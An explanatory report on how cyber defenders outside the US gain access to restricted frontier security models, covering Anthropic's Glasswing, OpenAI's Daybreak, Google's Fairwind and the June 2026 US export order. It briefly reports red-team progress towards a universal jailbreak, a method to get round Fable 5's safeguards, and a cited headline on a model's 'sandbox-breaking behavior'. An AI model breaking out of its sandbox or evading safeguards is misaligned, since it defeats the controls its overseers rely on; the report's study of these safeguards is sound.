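# Access to frontier AI for cyber defenders outside the developer's home country

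## What is early access to a frontier model, and why do defenders want it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Early access means that selected organisations can use such a model, or its full computer security abilities, before everyone else. The present debate began in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as able to surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not sell the model to the public. Through a programme also called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in that software. OpenAI, another American developer, has a programme with a similar aim, called Daybreak.

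The defenders seeking this access are people and organisations that protect computer systems, such as software companies, volunteers who maintain open-source code, banks, water utilities and government cyber agencies. Most are outside the United States, but the leading developers are American. A bank in Frankfurt runs much the same operating systems and browsers as a bank in New York, so it has the same flaws to worry about. Whether it may use the best flaw-finding model depends on a private company abroad and on that company's government. Anthropic has stated that it widens access in consultation with the US government. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. On 1 December, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reported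 one of the latest expansions, which lets verified security teams in the US public sector use the newest Mythos model on a cloud service for American government work.

### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for being unusually secure, for 27 years. Anthropic's own researchers explain how it worked in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. If an attacker reported a start roughly two billion positions away from the real data, the arithmetic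 overflowed, and the same number counted as both below the gap and above everything received so far. The system then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

The attacker's specially built message is an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. This one could only crash a machine, but anyone able to connect to the machine could send it, and could do so again after every restart. Other exploits give the attacker control of the machine. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while the software's own developers do not know about it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since made a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw.

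A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. It also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Specialists use the term N-day for the period when a flaw is known but many people have not yet installed the patch. This is why finders normally report a flaw to the maintainers in private and hold back the details. Anthropic allows itself to publish them no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after its report.

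Nobody has offered a model that can repair software but not attack it, and the discovery of the OpenBSD flaw shows why. The researchers gave Mythos Preview the program and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with a proof of concept, which is a small exploit that demonstrates the flaw. A maintainer needs this exploit to confirm that the report is true and that the patch works, but an attacker can use it unchanged. The model's skill at exploiting flaws was also not a separate component that Anthropic could remove. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train the model for this skill, and that the general improvements in coding and reasoning that made it better at patching also made it better at exploiting.

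A single flaw often gives an attacker little, and the hard part is combining several into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's ability to do this was what concerned Anthropic most, and was one of its main reasons for holding back a general release.

### How developers release such a model

The most closed form of early access is the restricted preview, in which only a chosen group can use the model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way on 7 April 2026. It said then that it did not plan to make that model generally available, and that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

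In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it said at the launch were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards and was open to any customer. Separate AI systems, known as classifiers, screened its requests. When they detected one that concerned cyberattacks, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the customer was told. Mythos 5 had the cyber safeguards lifted and was restricted to members of Project Glasswing. In more than 95% of Fable sessions, the classifiers were never triggered and the two versions performed practically alike. The versions differed when the classifiers were triggered, which for defenders meant during security work. Fable 5 also passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, and Anthropic planned to lift those safeguards separately for selected biology researchers.

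This changed what "early" means. In April the selected organisations had a model that nobody else had. Since June they and the public have received the same model at about the same time, and the selected organisations' head start is limited to the capabilities that the safeguards block. Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released the next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026.

Applying for access to the restricted version has become a more regular process. Until the autumn, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply to use models with fewer safeguards, covered only Opus and Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October 2026 the company relaunched the programme, adding Mythos and three tiers, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. (A red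 team attacks an organisation's systems with its permission to find the weak points.) Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Business customers can apply for any tier, and independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), large customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. These customers get the scanner's findings but can't use the model freely.

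OpenAI's Daybreak illustrates two layers of safeguards, filters around the model and refusals that the model learned in training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) set out two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, removes the filters from OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work, which refuse far less.

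OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login, shows how much the second layer matters. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model of that summer, complied with 1.5% of the requests in its public version and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. One sample request asked for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. A thief would want such a tool, and a red team might too. The Red model answered the request and the Blue one declined. The test measures only whether the model responds, not whether the answer is any good. It also reveals little about everyday defence, because it leaves out the work Daybreak Blue is meant for, such as reviewing code and checking patches.

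GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next general model, reached customers under a tighter version of the same scheme. OpenAI had delayed it in August because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. On 1 September 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of "alpha testers" would have Astra's full cyber abilities. OpenAI would not name them, but said they included the US government and companies in its trusted-access programme. It also said it would open the model further through Daybreak Blue once it was satisfied with how the model behaved. On 5 November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a related specialised model, for select Daybreak Red customers. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in one of OpenAI's exploit-building tests, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused every one. To judge what an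 organisation can do with Astra, one therefore needs to know its access tier.

With open weights, by contrast, the developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model (its weights, or parameters), and anyone can run the model on their own machines. Users can then remove the model's refusals by training it further, and the developer cannot notice this or take the model back. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the weights of any model described here.

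### Why defenders do not simply wait

A defender without early access could use the general release or wait for something better, but waiting carries a risk. Carlini and colleagues compare the new models with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but today they are a mainstay of defence. The researchers expect language models to go the same way in the long run. They are less confident about the years in between, when they think attackers could gain the advantage if developers release models carelessly. A restricted release is meant to let defenders secure the most important systems before comparable models become widely available. The researchers' employer sells the product, and Fortune reports that OpenAI also regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue. The reasoning does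 not depend on the motive, though, and if it is right for an American bank, it seems right for a foreign one too.

The other objection is that the generally released model refuses some security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the frontier models. In June, Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research, had told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and that the model would refuse some legitimate security work. Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards, and by its own count Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version. But it still blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a defender breaks into a system with permission to see whether it can be done.

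Some security researchers inside the programmes say that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The size of that disadvantage depends on how close open-weight models are to frontier models in capability, which can't be determined from the researchers' complaint.

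### What hosted access means

Except for open weights, every form of release described above is hosted access, meaning that customers use the model over the internet without receiving a copy of it. The model runs in a data centre belonging to the developer or to a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer's staff or software send it requests, often with a piece of code they want examined, and receive its answers. The customer pays by volume. In November 2026, Mythos 5.2 cost $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $40 per million received.

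Hosting a model lets the developer monitor how it is used. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required customers to let it keep all traffic for 30 days so that it could spot misuse spread over many requests, and it promised to log every time an employee looked at that traffic. Business customers disliked this. A foreign bank in particular might hesitate to leave its source code, and a list of the vulnerabilities in it, with a company under another country's law. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes an alternative that Anthropic began to offer later in 2026. The customer stores the 30 days of records on its own servers, and Anthropic runs occasional automated checks on them. Anthropic receives an alert if the checks find signs of an attack, but it cannot open the records. OpenAI verifies the identity of Daybreak users,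 monitors what they do, and since September has required individual members to log in with a physical security key.

Hosting also lets the developer, or a government with power over it, switch the model off. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reported on 15 June 2026 that the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company had disabled both worldwide. Some early testers, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept the older preview, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic has since restored both models. A defender that loses access keeps the patches it has already installed but can no longer check the next version of its software with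 the model.

### Operational access and evaluation access

Much of the dispute over access conflates operational access with evaluation access. Operational access is permission to use the model to find and fix flaws in one's own systems, as a bank would when scanning its code. A public institute that wants to judge how dangerous the model is needs evaluation access, which is permission to test the model itself.

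OpenAI's rules for its GPT-5.5 models show what operational access usually involves. An applicant describes its organisation and planned work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant access. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval for the most permissive model. The customer may examine only systems that it owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, and it may not resell the access or extend it to its own customers. Under these terms, a national cyber agency could scan a hospital's software with the hospital's authorisation, but it could not give the model to the hospital's technicians or to other organisations in the country.

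Evaluation access, by contrast, is for testing the model and its safeguards. Before Fable 5 launched, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried to break the model's safeguards. In a short period of testing, it made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards whatever the request. In November, UK AISI, the research organisation METR and a third tester, Frontier Design, examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. A government can learn from such testing what attackers may soon be able to do and whether a developer's safeguards hold. But the testing does not repair software, and it does not by itself entitle British banks to scan their systems with the model.

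The risks differ as well. An evaluation gives a few specialists access to the model for a limited time. To do much good, operational access has to reach staff at a great many organisations and last for as long as they keep changing their software. A government can reasonably want both, but an argument for one does not by itself justify the other. Officials who announce that they have obtained "access to Mythos" could mean either.

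## Who was given access first, and how were they chosen?

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named eleven partners, all headquartered in the United States. Seven are in or near San Francisco: Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, NVIDIA, the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft are in the Seattle area, the security company CrowdStrike is in Texas, and JPMorganChase is in New York.

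Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it described only as building or maintaining critical software infrastructure. *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, an article on the Financial Times' Chinese site (FT中文网), later described the whole first group as about 50 largely American companies. Business Today (2026) reported that the group included US government agencies. Until shortly before June, UK AISI was the only organisation outside the United States known to have access. Its access was for evaluation, and it published an assessment in April.

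The public list also left out some American members. At first, JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had named. On 21 April Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Bank of America had belonged to Glasswing from the start. By then, other US banks had also said they had access. European and British banks were still waiting, though Anthropic planned to admit some soon.

Anthropic chose the first group of partners itself. In the launch announcement, it invited open-source maintainers to apply but did not offer banks, utilities or foreign governments a way to do so. It explained that the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers anywhere can target. It also wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, but did not say whether this affected its choice of partners.

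The partners did not have to pay at first, because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. That would come to about $2 million each if some 50 organisations shared the credits equally. After the credits, the price was to be $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received, roughly three times what Mythos 5.2 cost in November. Anthropic also donated $4 million. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two projects that work on the security of open-source software, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* explains that maintainers needed help because they were already struggling with a growing number of bug reports, many of them written by AI.

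### The June expansion

Anthropic announced on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access, but the announcement did not list them. The new group included industries poorly represented in April, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits that maintain code other organisations rely on. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), the expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations, and Anthropic declined to name the new ones.

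A person familiar with the matter named 14 countries to FT中文网: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, and India is the only listed country that is not rich. The list may be close to complete, because the new group also had American members and the "more than 15" countries could therefore include the United States.

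FT中文网 also named nine of the organisations:

- the American login company Okta and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange
- Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom in South Korea
- Euroclear, which settles securities trades, and the payments network Swift, both in Belgium
- NATO and ENISA, the latter after talks between Anthropic and the European Commission

CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* adds a tenth, the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA).

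This membership did not guarantee access to later models. Ten days after the announcement, the US government issued its order against foreign access to Mythos 5. It relaxed the order on 26 June, first for more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, as reported in The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

### What the 100-million estimate favours

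Anthropic wrote that what the June partners had in common was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it did not explain how it reached that estimate.

By this measure, an organisation matters more if its code runs in many places, as with Samsung's phones and Swift's payment messages. Starting with such organisations makes sense when few can have access, because a single patch to widely used code can protect people in every country where they install it. But many companies with that reach are American, so even a criterion with no reference to nationality will select many American companies. Anthropic's April criterion, critical software infrastructure, has the same effect.

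National systems rank low by this measure. Only about 16 countries have more than 100 million inhabitants, so an attack confined to any other country could not reach Anthropic's figure even if it affected everyone there. Estonia, for example, runs most of its public services online for about 1.4 million people. An attack that shut these services down would be a national emergency, but it would affect far fewer people than a flaw in a popular phone. Software written for one country's hospitals or tax rules also ranks low, and foreign companies with access to the model have little reason to examine it.

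Anthropic did not apply the figure as a strict minimum. It gave the estimate for "most" partners, and both SK Telecom and KISA mainly serve South Korea, which has about 52 million people. Anthropic must have admitted them on other grounds or counted effects abroad. The number of people affected also leaves out how badly an attack would hurt them and whether the organisation could have found the flaw without the model. A regional water company usually lacks the large security teams that Apple and Google already employ.

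Excluded countries can also use the criterion to argue for inclusion. Project Glasswing had no Indian members at first. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026), the Indian industry association Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used around the world. Anthropic admitted India and other countries in June but did not name the Indian recipients.

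### Anthropic's rules since October

Since Anthropic relaunched its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026, organisations that were never invited to join Glasswing have been able to apply under published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what applicants must prove, with stricter requirements for higher tiers.

To apply for Defense Access, a company gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and confirms that it has basic protections such as a second login step. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. This tier covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic considers it sufficient for most operators of critical infrastructure.

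Red Team Access, for authorised break-in tests and exploit development, is harder to get. The organisation must run background checks on its staff, control the devices they use, and limit access to 75 people. It must also document its experience, which a testing firm can do with, for example, membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, or an accreditation such as Britain's CHECK. A smaller firm without such credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews in two weeks, but high demand has slowed them.

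Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks, with at most 25 users each. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target date for a decision. None of the tier requirements concerns nationality, but a European grid operator that wants the least restricted version must accept that a foreign government will take part in the review. Glasswing members chosen in April or June still have an advantage, because Anthropic said it would move existing members into the top tier, while new applicants must show that Red Team Access is not enough for their work.

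Applications have made it easier for companies outside the original group to get access. Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced on 21 November that it had access to Mythos 5.2 but did not disclose its tier. A company needs separate approval to use the model on behalf of its clients. Under the managed-service option, clients receive only work that the company's own staff have reviewed.

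### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI relied on applications earlier than Anthropic did. Its programme, then called Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TestingCatalog reported in April that OpenAI was widening it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. These figures are not directly comparable with Glasswing's 50 organisations, because they partly count people and because OpenAI offered a different model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a general model trained to refuse less security work.

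Individuals, companies and governments apply separately to OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor resembles Anthropic's preference for organisations with wide reach, but OpenAI has not quantified it or explained how it weighs the four factors against each other. A small national agency therefore cannot judge its chances from these criteria.

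Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue. This limit matters more than it did in the summer because, as of late November, Daybreak Blue alone does not reduce refusals on the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Fewer refusals require Daybreak Red, which is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. An independent maintainer who passes every identity check can still have the same restrictions on these models as the public. OpenAI offers subsidised credits to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, but these do not guarantee access to a particular model.

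On 21 July, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model, for governments and "trusted partners". Google DeepMind (2026) said it restricted access because the model is useful to both attackers and defenders. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had published no selection criteria.

Google began the Fairwind Program on 2 September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) listed three priority groups: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and technology platforms whose software protects millions of other users. Only the platforms need wide reach, so a small country's cyber agency or a local hospital network fits Google's description better than Anthropic's 100-million estimate. Google counted more than 650 partners "globally"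 and showed the logos of some, but did not break the total down by country.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* adds that Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams and may not share or sell it. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those that are not yet customers to instructions for becoming one. A public agency that uses another cloud provider might therefore have to take on a new supplier before Google considers its application.

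Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, to a set of Fairwind defenders and its own teams, in a version without cyber guardrails. A version with guardrails was planned for paying developers and subscribers later. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), which reported the launch on 1 October, does not give the number of defenders in the first group or the rule for choosing them from Fairwind's members.

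### The cohorts compared

The table lists the main groups by the date of the announcement or report. The numbers measure different things, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Date in 2026 | Programme and model | Number admitted | Known countries | Stated criterion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing, Mythos Preview | 11 named partners and more than 40 others | United States; United Kingdom (UK AISI, for evaluation) | Builds or maintains critical software infrastructure | Anthropic; FT中文网 |
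| April | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned | Not published | Verified defender; teams protecting critical software | TestingCatalog |
| 2 June | Glasswing, Mythos Preview | About 150 | United States and the 14 countries listed above | Attack on its code could be catastrophic; meets security requirements | Anthropic; FT中文网 |
| 26 June | Mythos 5, after the US order | More than 100 | United States only | "Trusted" US organisation | The Business Times |
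| 21 July | Google's pilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Not published | Not published | Government or trusted partner | TechRepublic |
| 2 September | Fairwind, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | More than 650 | "Globally", no breakdown | Government, critical infrastructure or core technology platform | Flynn |
| 1 October | Fairwind, Gemini 4 Argon | Not published | Not published | "Trusted" cyber defender | Help Net Security |
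| 6 October | Cyber Verification Program, Mythos 5.1 and later | Not published | India, from one company's own announcement | Evidence of identity, security work and safeguards, by tier | Anthropic; The Tech Portal |
| 5 November | Daybreak Red, GPT-6 Cyber | A limited number | Not published | Daybreak Red membership and separate approval | The Vanguard USA; OpenAI |
| 1 December | Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's US government cloud | Not published | United States only | Verified public-sector security team | unwire.hk |

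### How concentrated is access?

The first Glasswing group was heavily American. All the named partners are American, and FT中文网's description of the rest is consistent with this. But the named partners make up only about a fifth of the group, so nobody outside Anthropic and those close to it can give the exact American share.

The uncertainty is much greater for June. Two of the ten organisations named in the press are American and eight are not. If the list of 14 countries is right, the 12 besides Belgium and South Korea must each have at least one member, which brings the minimum outside the United States to 20. All of the other 130 or so could be American, or as few as two, so the American share of the June group could be anywhere from about 1% to 87%. The ten known names do not narrow this range because they are not a random sample. Some organisations announced their own membership, and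 journalists learned of others from unnamed sources.

Even with a full list of partners, their headquarters would be a poor guide to who uses a model or benefits from it. JPMorganChase has staff and customers in many countries, and programmers all over the world maintain Linux. NATO's headquarters are in Belgium, but its members are spread across two continents. The list also would not show how much each partner used the model. Anthropic has not published how its partners divided the $100 million in credits, and one large company may have scanned more code than a dozen small ones.

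StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program for state, local, tribal and territorial* describes a later fund of up to $15 million for governments within the United States. In August Anthropic announced a larger fund of $35 million in credits to help open-source developers fix flaws and make critical infrastructure more secure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Open-source developers work in many countries, but how much of the $35 million goes abroad is not public.

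The developers also have not published how many applicants they turned down, from which countries, or why, so a country's absence from the known lists could have several explanations. Its organisations may have failed a security check or never applied, a developer may have passed them over, or they may have access and prefer not to say so. Anthropic tells rejected applicants that they can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

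## What power does the United States government have over foreign access?

In April 2026 the US government tried to limit access to Mythos by telling Anthropic that it objected. In June it issued a legal order, and Anthropic shut off its newest models the same day. The government withdrew the order later that month, but it still has a say in who receives the least restricted models.

### An objection without an order

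At the end of April, Anthropic planned to admit about 70 more organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relayed reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. Officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power for so many users. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States, was already using Mythos, and The Decoder reported a concern that new users would limit the government's own access. That concern applies to any new user, American or foreign, however trusted, because all of them take up computing capacity.

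Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported on 1 May Anthropic's answer that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about bringing in more parties. A month later, Anthropic announced the June expansion of about 150 organisations, twice the number the White House had opposed. It is unclear whether officials had changed their minds or events had simply made their objection moot.

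Anthropic had reasons to take such an objection seriously even without a legal order. Earlier in the year, after talks with Anthropic about military use of its models failed, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries. By late April the White House was considering an executive action that would let government agencies use Anthropic's models despite the label.

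### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June, and received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

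The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic shut them off for everyone because, as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Cisco, Dragos and some other early testers also kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the letter did not name.

The government first relaxed its restrictions on 26 June, when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the institutions on an attached list, Annex A, without an export licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies, all in the United States. The exemption also covered these institutions' foreign employees. Access, which two weeks earlier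 had depended on the user's nationality, now depended on the user's employer. A German engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, but an equally qualified engineer at a company in Munich could not.

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, although the reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards and Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted. This sequence would make sense if officials trusted checks on users more than filters on their requests. In his letter, Lutnick gave little explanation beyond "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

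On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for its present and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

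Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations, but not to everyone who had been promised it. It wrote that it was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. On 1 July, a European member of Glasswing still could not use Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a US export licence to do so. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile.

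### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for US controls on items with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations.

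BIS normally publishes lists of the items it controls, but it can also notify a single company in confidence, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June. It became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

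The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed export doctrine. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing a Canadian engineer in Seattle the controlled design of a jet engine counts as an export even though no document crosses a border, because the engineer can take the knowledge home. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreigners for this purpose.

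The letter relied on two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One, in the 2018 act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither provision obviously supports an order against the citizens of every country. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule in this way.

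### Is using a hosted model an export?

Whether the order was lawful depends largely on what a foreign user of a hosted model receives. The user gets the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote its analysis at the end of June.

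Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tests the arguments the government could make in reply. The most plausible one concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a rival can copy part of a model's ability this way, access could be seen as a slow transfer of the technology. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The regulations also exempt object code from the deemed export rule. Object code is the machine-readable form in which companies ship most programs, and a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code, so it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

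Alternatively, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains the information needed to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the dispute about whether anything was released, because the user plainly receives the answer. The argument would fit some of what Mythos can produce better than it would fit answers to ordinary coding questions. But the June letter controlled the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or items.

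Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explicit power over remote access to controlled items. The law firm Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The bill suggests this but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims.

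The government would probably have a stronger legal case for stopping a developer from handing over the weights themselves. Weights are much closer to what the regulations mean by technology, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled them explicitly, but the Trump administration abandoned it. An allied government might want its own copy of Mythos in its own data centre so that nobody in Washington could switch it off, but US export law would give the clearest grounds for refusing this form of access.

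On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to annul the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. The doubts about the order's legality did not immediately help defenders abroad, because Anthropic obeyed it the evening it was issued, despite disagreeing with it.

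### The case for home-government control

Anthropic itself accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. A model that can write working exploits is valuable to foreign intelligence services, and it would be odd for a private company alone to decide who may have one. The company earns more when it admits more customers, and voters can't replace its executives. It also knows less than the government about some applicants. For example, an intelligence agency may have learned that a foreign company has close ties to a rival government's security services but be unable to tell the developer how it found out.

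Something like this seems to have worried officials in June. Semafor reported that the United States was concerned about Glasswing partners with close links to China, and that this reportedly meant a South Korean telecommunications provider. The administration also feared more generally that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models. Mayer Brown doubts much of the order's legal reasoning, but accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear a factual basis.

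Timing is another argument for early restrictions. If an adversary obtains a set of exploits or trains its own model on the answers, nobody can take them back. A government that waits for proof of harm may therefore act too late, whereas it can lift an unnecessary restriction after two weeks. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass pointed to this speed in defending the department's handling of the case. He said the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI while safeguarding its security. CIA Director John Ratcliffe went further and compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

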